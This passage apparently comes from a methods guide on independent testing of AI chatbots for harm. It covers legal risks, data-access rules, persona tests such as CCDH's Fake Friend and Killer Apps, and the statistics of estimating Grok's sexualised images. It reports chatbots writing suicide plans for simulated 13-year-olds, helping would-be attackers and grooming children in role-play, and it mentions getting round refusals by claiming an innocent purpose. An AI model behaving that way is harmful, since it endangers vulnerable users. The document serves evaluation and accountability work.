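Care and good legal advice can reduce most of these risks. Child sexual abuse material is different, because making or possessing it is a crime and research is generally no excuse. A tester who asks a model for such an image to test its safeguards may have committed the offence if the model generates one.

In Britain the ban covers AI-generated images. American law is more complicated, as *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) explains. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of wholly invented children, but obscene images remain illegal, and several appeals courts have held that the Constitution doesn't protect images altered from photographs of real children. A tester can't safely rely on these distinctions, because nobody knows in advance what a model will produce.

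So most groups don't run the test. Instead, they may count images that others have already published, or check whether a model will undress adults in photographs. A model that does so probably has weak safeguards, but this doesn't prove how it would respond to a photograph of a child. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that criminal liability was also keeping British developers from testing their own models.

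In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception that would let ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers could check models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

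The scheme is now part of the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a "Technology Testing Defence" under which the Secretary of State may permit relevant organisations to possess AI models optimised to make abuse images, for purposes such as testing what the models can do. The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. People preventing, detecting or investigating crime have a defence, but according to the factsheet they must prove that this was their purpose.

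The Act does not authorise anyone to test until ministers use the power it gives them. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In August, the official text still listed the new offence as not in force. A group without explicit permission should assume that the old prohibition applies to it.

The scheme will also leave out most civil society groups, because ministers choose the testers. Having ministers choose is a sensible precaution against offenders posing as researchers, but it favours established bodies such as the industry-funded IWF.

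The United States has no comparable scheme. Riana Pfefferkorn and other Stanford scholars want Congress to protect good-faith testing for abuse imagery from criminal and civil liability. DiResta and Szóka would extend that protection to outside auditors.

### Visa bans and subpoenas

The US government has also acted against individual campaigners. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa ban on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". That December the government imposed bans on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, according to Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025).

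Ahmed is British, but he is a permanent resident of the United States, and his wife and child are American citizens. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that the government sought to remove him under a law that allows deportation on foreign policy grounds. He sued on 24 December, alleging that officials were punishing him for constitutionally protected research and advocacy, and the next day a judge temporarily barred them from detaining him.

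The government argues that foreigners have been working to censor Americans and burden American technology companies with unfair regulation. Rubio has accused foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" in places where they have no authority. This argument applies far better to Breton, who held public office and helped enforce EU rules on platforms, than to Ahmed, who can lobby and publish but can't order anyone to remove a post.

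Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's suit on 8 September 2026 without deciding whether the government was right. She said that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). She kept the ban on his detention in place for five business days so that he could appeal. *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026), a CCDH post, says that CCDH asked her to extend the ban. It also quotes her remark that Rubio had acted "without a hint of irony" in the name of free expression.

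Researchers have had more success against the policy as a whole. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026, and on 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment. He wrote that non-citizens could reasonably fear for their status "simply because they work in content moderation" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension covered another paragraph of the policy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's case file, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

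The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, says that fear of the policy has led some researchers to cut back their work or stop speaking in public. The institute has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because researchers who might lose the right to live with their families have a strong reason to stay quiet. Groups with non-citizen staff in the United States now need immigration advice as well as a libel check before they publish.

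A company that is party to a lawsuit can also use a subpoena, a demand backed by a court, to seek documents from outsiders. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI sent the subpoenas while defending a suit in which Musk challenged its plans to restructure as a more conventional company. The recipients included Encode, which had campaigned for a California AI safety law, SB 53, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog.

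Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Musk did not fund the group, and objected that OpenAI had also demanded Encode's private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for the names of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

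It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether its opponent in court was paying for a campaign against it, but demanding a list of journalists and former employees went well beyond that. The subpoenas concerned campaigning rather than product tests, but a group that tests products could receive the same demand. It is safer to keep the names of confidential sources out of the test files and to decide at the start which records the investigation needs, because destroying documents after a subpoena arrives may be an offence.

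### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU gives some investigators a right to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The article applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. It sets different rules for public and non-public data.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
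|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | "Vetted" researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | The national regulator where the platform is based |
| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | Studying systemic risks in the EU, or how well platforms reduce them |
| Shared conditions | Independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security, and a request limited to what the research needs | The same, plus free publication of the results |

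"Systemic risks" include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to minors and gender-based violence. Under the law's preamble, a research organisation may include a civil society group that does scientific research to support its public interest mission. A technical non-profit such as AI Forensics could plausibly qualify, while a group that mainly litigates would find it harder. Vetted access began only in October 2025. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

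A group that asks for public data depends heavily on the company's cooperation, as AlgorithmWatch found. In June 2025 it asked X for data for a system it was building to detect "nudify" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent. X replied that the application "fails to demonstrate" a link to the systemic risks in the law, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual staff, but received no answer.

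X's reason is hard to accept here, because the law names gender-based violence as a systemic risk. The same reason would justify refusing a vague application. The DSA Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that tracks such requests, found the same wording in many other refusals, which suggests it is a standard reply.

Unlike X, Apple and Google gave AlgorithmWatch fairly easy access to data from their app stores, where early tests found few obvious nudify tools. Meta offered access on burdensome conditions, some of which made it difficult to report harmful content. However, Meta also blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and was suing one provider of such tools. Because X refused access, AlgorithmWatch could report least about the platform where it thought the problem was worst.

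At the end of 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for offences including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Marsh welcomed the fine but called it hesitant after such long-running violations. DiResta and Szóka write that Musk's supporters and allies in the US government called the fine censorship, though a duty to share data with researchers doesn't require a platform to remove anything. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

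Article 40 covers Grok's public posts because X is a designated platform. It doesn't cover a company's hiring software or a welfare office's risk score, and it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the service. The EU's AI Act regulates many such systems, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it gives researchers and civil society no equivalent right to data.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

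A right to data is also little help to someone who wants to test a chatbot without losing their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a safe harbour in which AI companies would promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Because a company can't easily tell a tester from a malicious user, independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

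*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Testers would report flaws on a standard form with enough detail for others to reproduce them. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of harms and protect the people who sent them. A shared centre would pass each report to every affected developer, since a prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards often works on other models.

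These proposals depend heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. X would hardly have accepted that CCDH was acting in good faith. Independent vetting therefore matters more to a campaigning group than to a university laboratory, and the vetting body would have to accept people who intend to criticise the company. Early disclosure is also a problem, because a company that is warned before publication can fix the fault and then say that nobody can reproduce it. The fix is good for users, and the group can protect its finding by saving complete, dated records before it sends the company its report.

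Companies have adopted only parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid outsiders to find ways round some of their safeguards, particularly those against help with biological weapons. But the companies set the scope and often choose the participants, and confidentiality terms can prevent publication. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Adoption is voluntary, and companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

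Government policy leaves a similar gap. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but testing whether a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. Testers without a promise from the company should save a copy of each reply outside the account as soon as it arrives, because a ban may cut off access to the chat history.

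## Testing chatbots by posing as users

In a persona test, researchers pose as users of a chatbot, which requires little more than an account and patience. Deciding what to ask and how to judge the answers is harder, and a poor choice in either can affect the result more than a real change in the chatbot would.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)'s *Fake Friend* (2025) is a useful example of the procedure because it lists every prompt and explains most of the choices behind the test. In the summer of 2025, CCDH's researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-old Americans. One persona was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. They worked through 20 prepared prompts on each account and recorded the conversations, which lasted up to two hours each. They then sent all 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times each and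 judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

### The procedure, step by step

Investigators can take their definition of harm from the company's own rules, clinical guidance or the law, or they can write one. CCDH counted a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. This definition is broad, since even a reply with a clear warning can meet it. CCDH also argued that many replies broke OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI can't easily object to that standard because it wrote it. People usually notice that a definition is vague when two coders disagree about the same reply, or when readers can't tell why one published example counted and another didn't.

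Building a persona includes choosing its age and country, how troubled it is, and how openly it says so. CCDH based its three personas on research into the most severe harms that vulnerable teenagers face online, so they don't represent typical teenagers. It had no adult persona for comparison. If an adult account gets the same replies as a child's, the chatbot's age protections probably have little effect. If two accounts with identical personas get clearly different replies, saved memories or a hidden setting may be affecting the test.

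CCDH drew on earlier research and on forums where people discuss self-harm to write its prompts, which varied widely in severity. Some were about methods of suicide, while others were about whether picking at skin slows healing or which foods relieve stress. The failure rate is an average over all the prompts, so a group can raise or lower it by changing the mix. In one prompt, the supposed user also claimed an innocent purpose, a common way to get around refusals, so that prompt tested something different from the rest. It helps to add harmless prompts, such as a teenager asking how to support a sad friend, because a chatbot that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If slightly rewording the prompts changes the result a lot, the result mostly reflects the wording.

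The choice between testing through the app and testing through the API mattered more in *Fake Friend* than the headline figure of 53% suggests. CCDH's account of the API runs doesn't mention giving the model a persona or an age. Only one of the 60 prompts states an age, though several others mention school or parents. The 53% therefore mostly measures what the model told a person of unknown age, and a reply about alcohol that is dangerous for a child may be reasonable for an adult. Press coverage blurred the difference between the API runs and the conversations with the three fake teenagers. Vilcarino (2025), in *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*, wrote that those conversations had produced the 1,200 responses.

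An error here can show up as a disagreement between results from the app and the API. In the app, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful reply, but only 36 did through the API, even though each was tried 20 times there. CCDH suggested that hidden instructions might make the app more compliant. The testers' behaviour is at least as likely an explanation, because in the app they built up a conversation, took up the chatbot's own suggestions and pressed it again when it refused.

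Repeating a prompt shows how consistent the replies to it are, but learning about other questions takes more prompts. CCDH ran 60 prompts 20 times each, and would have learned far more about such questions from 1,200 different prompts. The usual mistake is to report all the runs as one large sample.

People can code the replies, or software can do it once people have checked a sample of its decisions. Coders should follow written rules, and when comparing products they shouldn't know which chatbot wrote each reply. If they chose "harmful" for most of the replies they found hardest to code, they may have been leaning towards the expected result.

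Two people should label the same replies separately and report how often they agreed. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if the coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. If each coder labels half the replies harmful, they would agree on about half by chance, so agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. In *Fake Friend*, a second researcher checked the first one's coding and a third helped settle disagreements. That would catch slips, but a checker who sees the original label tends to accept it, and CCDH gave no agreement figure.

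**Investigators should seek the company's reply**, because the company may know about a setting or a delay that no tester could see. If the reply names a condition that the investigators never recorded, that is a problem for their findings. Common Sense Media asks companies for information before testing and shows them its findings before publication, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Companies can correct facts but can't edit the work. OpenAI replied to *Fake Friend* in more general terms, saying that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to contact professionals or people they trust, PBS reported. ChatGPT had often given the testers a crisis hotline, sometimes along with help it should have refused.

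A published report should give the prompts, dates, model versions, coding rules and full counts, and leave out details that would help someone hurt themselves. Small wording errors can change what a figure means. One of CCDH's headings says that ChatGPT gave harmful responses to "53% of prompts", but 53% is the share of responses that were harmful. Through the API, 60% of prompts drew at least one harmful response.

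Publishing the prompts lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets the company fix the chatbot's replies to those prompts and little else. A good retest therefore combines the old prompts with new ones. If the chatbot improves only on the old ones, the company has probably patched those replies. A good retest also runs the old model alongside the new one while both are available. CCDH did this later in 2025, when it sent 120 prompts each to GPT-4o, the model tested in *Fake Friend*, and its successor GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the newer model gave harmful replies more often.

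### How precise is the 53%?

A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with a sample, allowing only for chance in the sampling. If all 1,200 responses were independent, the 95% interval would extend about 3 percentage points on each side of the result (1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 / 1,200)).

The 1,200 responses weren't independent, because 20 runs of one prompt tend to come out alike. The standard correction is to divide the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The correlation is 0 if runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always get the same verdict. The corrected number is the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,200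 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 114.

*Fake Friend* contains enough information to estimate the real correlation between runs of the same prompt. Through the API, 24 of the prompts never drew a harmful response, while the other 36 drew one in 638 of their 720 runs, or 89%. Most prompts therefore drew harmful responses either nearly every time or never, so the correlation must be about 0.75 or higher.

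| Correlation between runs of one prompt | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all runs independent) | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 0.5 | 114 | ±9 points |
| 0.75 (lowest value that fits the data) | 79 | ±11 points |
| 1 (every run of a prompt alike) | 60 | ±13 points |

With a margin of 11 points, the failure rate for prompts of this kind could be anywhere from 42% to 64%, so it may not be more than half. Differences between topics are also uncertain. Altiorem's *Fake friend* reports that prompts about eating disorders had the highest failure rate, at 66%, which implies about 47% for the other two topics combined. With only 20 prompts on each topic, a gap of that size could easily come from CCDH's choice of questions.

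CCDH's introduction called the harmful outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". The claim that they are reproducible is well supported. Sending the same 60 prompts to the same model again would very probably give a figure within about two points of 53%, because each prompt produces such consistent results. The wider margins apply when generalising to other prompts. They are also optimistic, because they treat the 60 prompts as a random sample from a larger set, even though CCDH chose them.

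None of these margins measures prevalence, which depends on how many teenagers ask such questions, how they word them and what the app replies to a known minor. A 53% failure rate in the tests is compatible with harm in one in 20 teenage conversations or in one in 20,000.

The strongest finding in *Fake Friend* is that ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan and several goodbye notes on an account registered to a 13-year-old. CCDH has the recording, which is enough, without any statistics, to show that a very serious harm is possible.

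### Comparing ten chatbots

In its next large test, in November and December 2025, CCDH worked with the broadcaster CNN to compare ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios about school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, and CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps* on 11 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Across the ten chatbots, about 75% of responses assisted the would-be attacker and 12% discouraged him, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

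Along with asking for help with an attack, the testers included clues to the persona's motives, such as racist language or political grievances, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International. The conversations gradually moved towards violence, Android Authority reported. This context makes the test reasonable, because a question about where to buy a rifle is usually innocent, but a chatbot that can see the whole conversation has reason to answer differently when the same user has just praised a massacre. It also makes classifying the responses harder, since coders have to decide whether publicly available information counts as assistance in that context.

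When every product gets the same script, an unusually harsh set of prompts raises all the failure rates, so large differences between products are more trustworthy than any single rate. Small differences are less trustworthy because they can depend on very few responses. The 720 responses come to 72 per chatbot, which is what 18 scenarios in two countries would give with two coded replies in each conversation. Scores of 97.2% and 95.8% are 70 and 69 out of 72, so a single coding decision could erase the difference.

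The 72 responses aren't independent either, because they come from only 18 scenarios. If a chatbot always responded to a scenario in the same way, its effective sample would be 18, and a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour but still eyebrow-raising, which is about right. The widely quoted "8 in 10" counts the chatbots that helped in more than half of their responses, so a few different replies could move a chatbot near that cut-off across it.

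The gap between the most and least compliant chatbots is much too large for these doubts to explain. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI each refused in more than half of their responses, but only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses and often offering a crisis helpline.

Claude's result is good evidence that better safeguards were feasible at the time. A general-purpose chatbot already on the market could recognise many of these conversations and respond well, so a competitor can't easily argue that the problem had no technical solution. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), an academic test of four chatbots with different prompts, also found Claude the most resistant. However, the reported results cover only would-be attackers, so they don't show how often Claude turned away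 a novelist or a frightened pupil asking similar questions. Claude also failed to discourage the attacker in about a quarter of its responses.

*Killer Apps* describes the products as they were in late 2025. Mark Follman, a journalist who has reported on mass shootings for more than a decade, later tested the chatbots for Mother Jones and found that safeguards added since then still had limits, according to Longreads (2026). One reporter's test can't show how often the safeguards fail, but it makes CCDH's finding harder to dismiss as out of date.

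### Scripts and open conversations

Scripted prompts may miss harms that develop slowly. A chatbot that refuses direct sexual requests may still, over several hours, start acting as a child's boyfriend and urge her to hide the relationship from her parents. Two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, looked for this kind of harm in 2025 on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming or sexual exploitation.

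The transcripts show how a harmful relationship develops better than scripted tests could. The rate is much harder to interpret than CCDH's 53%, because the testers didn't use a fixed set of inputs. A tester who types fast gets more replies per hour, including harmful ones. A tester who plays along with a flirtatious character will log more harm than one who changes the subject, and a single character in a romantic role could account for dozens of the 669. The rate also depends on which characters the testers chose, since Character.AI's users have created an enormous number of them.

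The timings in *Fake Friend* are also hard to interpret. CCDH reported that ChatGPT produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes and goodbye notes after 72, but those figures depend partly on when the tester asked for each one. They might mean that ChatGPT produced them only after an hour of pressure, or just that the tester hadn't asked earlier.

Investigators can reduce these problems without going back to a script. They can pick the most popular characters instead of the ones that seem most likely to produce harm, and write down in advance how the persona will respond to flirtation, refusal or concern. Several testers should talk to each character. If their results differ widely, the findings depend partly on who is testing. The share of conversations with at least one serious harm is a more robust measure than the number of harms per hour, because one bad conversation can't dominate it.

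### Testing what a company has promised

When a company has advertised a safeguard, investigators can test whether it works as described, which avoids much of the argument over what counts as harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, tested OpenAI's form for reporting content in the EU. In September 2025, its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, drew harmful replies from ChatGPT and reported them. The result is the title of the Center's report, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Coders needed no judgement to decide whether OpenAI had answered. The sample was narrow, though, because all the reports came from two conversations with one persona.

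The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), describes more than 4,000 prompts. About half were sent between 13 July and 17 August, before the teen version of ChatGPT was launched, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

Its best-designed part tested crisis referrals. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and marked 201 that called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded whether each reply named one. The share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, though it rose for some topics.

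| Topic of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Other measures changed less or improved. The share of replies offering any resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, fell from 77% to 74%, and the share encouraging the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the experts thought needed none. The referrals look badly matched to need, and this finding is more useful than the drop in the average.

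The institute acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of the teen version from any change OpenAI made to the underlying model over the summer. Sending the same prompts from an adult account in both periods would have helped, because if hotline referrals had fallen there too, a change to the model would be the more likely cause. The institute also did not calculate agreement between coders. This matters little for hotline referrals, since a reply either names a hotline or doesn't, but more for the experts' opinions on the quality of replies.

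The dispute with OpenAI was about parental alerts. OpenAI had said it would notify parents "in certain high-risk situations, such as indications of potential self-harm". The institute opened more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account before the conversation started. Testers then spent up to an hour explicitly disclosing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder, but no alert came. Four alerts did arrive on accounts that had been in use for weeks, two before the launch and two after. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious the latest message was.

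When the institute shared its draft, OpenAI replied that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to a help page. The delay is presumably why OpenAI publicly objected, as ABC News reported, that "the bulk of their testing" may have come too early. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Geoffrey Fowler, a member of the institute's team, wrote that alerts had also failed on accounts linked for well over three hours (Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

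OpenAI's objection seriously weakens the institute's explanation. The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, while some of the new ones had been linked for less than three hours. Either difference could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. The assessment omits the most important figure, which is how many new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. The date of each run also matters, because two of the four personas had eating disorders and OpenAI did not turn on eating disorder alerts until 10 September.

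Still, the objection doesn't fully explain the alerts' failures. Some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no alerts. One of the pre-launch alerts came three days after the first serious disclosure, on an account that testers used for several weeks. And a parent who links an account during a crisis would want to know that alerts won't work for the first three hours. OpenAI's documentation already cautioned that updates to parental controls might be delayed, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain*, but the institute's testers learned of the specific delay only from OpenAI's review.

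OpenAI's claim about "the bulk" of the testing is also too broad. Most of the 4,000 prompts were unrelated to the alert experiment, and the referral results do not depend on when a parent linked an account. The institute could run a better test of the alerts with little effort. It could link a new set of accounts a day in advance, give half of them a history of sensitive conversations, and then make the same disclosure on all of them.

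The institute also tested OpenAI's promise to estimate users' ages and move likely minors to the teen version. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and eventually saying they were 13. OpenAI never switched the accounts. This is strong evidence that a child can use the adult version for a week, though OpenAI's system also uses signals such as how long an account has existed, and might do better over a longer period.

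### Why 41% does not mean ChatGPT improved

On 23 November 2026 CCDH published another test of OpenAI's promises, *Safety Not Found*. CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple ways to get around a refusal. Parental alerts failed in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That article gets CCDH's name slightly wrong and doesn't include the sample size, prompts or coding rules.

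The drop from 53% in *Fake Friend* to 41% in *Safety Not Found* does not show that ChatGPT got safer. The 53% came from an older model through the API, mostly without a stated age, while *Safety Not Found* tested protections for children. The coding may also differ, since CCDH added whether ChatGPT encouraged emotional dependence, which *Fake Friend* did not measure. If CCDH wrote new prompts, a difference in harshness could account for the whole gap. Even with two equally harsh sets of 60 prompts, each run as in 2025, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points, more than the 12-point drop.

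It would be equally unsound to draw the opposite conclusion, that the results got worse, by comparing the 82% with the 2025 tests on the app. In those tests, the testers were free to press the chatbot again after a refusal, and they got harmful replies to 75% of the prompts.

It is also unclear which prompts the 82% covers. If it covers all of them after a second attempt, the bypasses overcame about 70% of the initial refusals. If it covers only those that ChatGPT refused at first, the total failure rate after two attempts was about 89%. A report should state which responses are in the denominator.

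*Safety Not Found* also seems to contradict the institute's assessment from seven weeks earlier, which found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm. CCDH reported that ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm and wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old. Both findings may be accurate, because the institute based its worst rating largely on ChatGPT's failure to refer teenagers to help, while CCDH counted harmful content and deliberately tried to get round refusals. The two groups could find out how much of the disagreement is real by exchanging prompts and coding each other's transcripts.

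## Counting harmful outputs in public use

When a chatbot posts its output publicly, investigators can estimate how often real users get harmful outputs by counting them. Three organisations did this with the images Grok posted on X around New Year 2026, and got three different figures. In late December 2025, X gave users a one-click way to edit any posted picture with Grok, and many asked it to undress people. X limited the feature to paying users about eleven days later.

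### From a sample to a total

An estimate of this kind takes six steps:

1. Find the total number of outputs that the system posted in a fixed period.
2. Draw a random sample, so that every output has the same chance of selection.
3. Write down what counts as harmful.
4. Classify every output in the sample, usually with software.
5. Check the software's work by hand, including some of the outputs it passed as harmless.
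6. Multiply the harmful share by the total, and give a range.

A count of harmful outputs is only a minimum if the total number of outputs is unknown. On 31 December, Copyleaks, an AI detection company, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream of Grok's images it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH later estimated an average of 190 sexualised images a minute. CCDH's figure was higher partly because it used a much broader definition and covered the busiest days, but also because CCDH could scale up its findings using a total, while Copyleaks reported only the images it had seen.

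Drawing a random sample of posts from X is hard because a search may favour recent or popular ones. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) avoided this problem in their Delft University of Technology study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by visiting Grok's public replies page at random times of day for five weeks and saving the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. This method gives an approximately random sample of conversations, but not the total number of conversations, which is needed to estimate how many harmful outputs there were overall.

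### Three counts of Grok's images

AI Forensics published first, on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and used one of Google's Gemini models to judge who was in them and what they were wearing. The report calls the collection "not exhaustive" and doesn't extrapolate from the results.

On 22 January, The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each published an estimate. Conger and colleagues at the Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. It classified them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026).

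| | Bouchaud (AI Forensics) | Conger and colleagues (The New York Times) | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January for the images, 31 December to 8 January for the total | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images classified | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Category | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar, or images of sexual fluids |
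| Classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Two AI models | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 3 million of 4.6 million |

Much of the gap between CCDH's 65% and the Times's 41% comes from their definitions. CCDH counted sexualised images of men, women and children, while the Times counted only those of women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, about 53% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women, which halves the gap.

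The Times's method may explain most of the rest. The Times counted an image only if two models both flagged it, so it left out any image that either model missed. If each model caught 90% of the images it should have, the two together would catch about 81%, which would turn a true 53% into 43%. This is a good reason to believe the Times's description of its estimate as conservative.

Bouchaud's figure for women is 43% (81% of 53%), close to the Times's 41%. The match is probably partly luck, because the two sets of images have only one day in common and most of Bouchaud's period came before the surge. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

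The two totals fit together better. CCDH's period was two days longer than the Times's, and its total was about 0.2 million higher. Those two days, 29 and 30 December, fall within the nine days for which the Times counted 311,762 images, so the extra 0.2 million is possible if most of those images came at the end. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* repeats a claim that many analytics services like the one the Times used have reliable data because they use X's API. Still, totals from similar services could share an error that only X could rule out.

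### Sampling error and classifier error

Sampling error adds very little uncertainty to the estimate of 3 million. CCDH's classifier flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Across 4.6 million images, that is about 30,000 either way, so if the classifier made no mistakes, the total would lie between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

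The classifier made some mistakes. CCDH reports an "F1 accuracy score of 95%" for it. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged images that really belong in the category, and recall (*R*), the share of images in the category that the classifier flags. The formula is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a score of 95% does not mean that 95% of images were classified correctly.

The true number of sexualised images in the sample is the number flagged, multiplied by the classifier's precision and divided by its recall. If both are 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out and 12,995 is correct. But a classifier with 90.5% precision and perfect recall also has an F1 of 95%, and in that case Grok would have posted about 2.7 million sexualised images. With perfect precision and 90.5% recall, the F1 is the same but the estimate rises to about 3.3 million.

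The published score allows for an error of up to about 300,000 in either direction, ten times the sampling error. The real error is probably smaller, since few classifiers have such a large gap between precision and recall. It could also be larger if CCDH measured the score on images that were easier to judge than Grok's. Publishing precision and recall separately would have removed most of this uncertainty.

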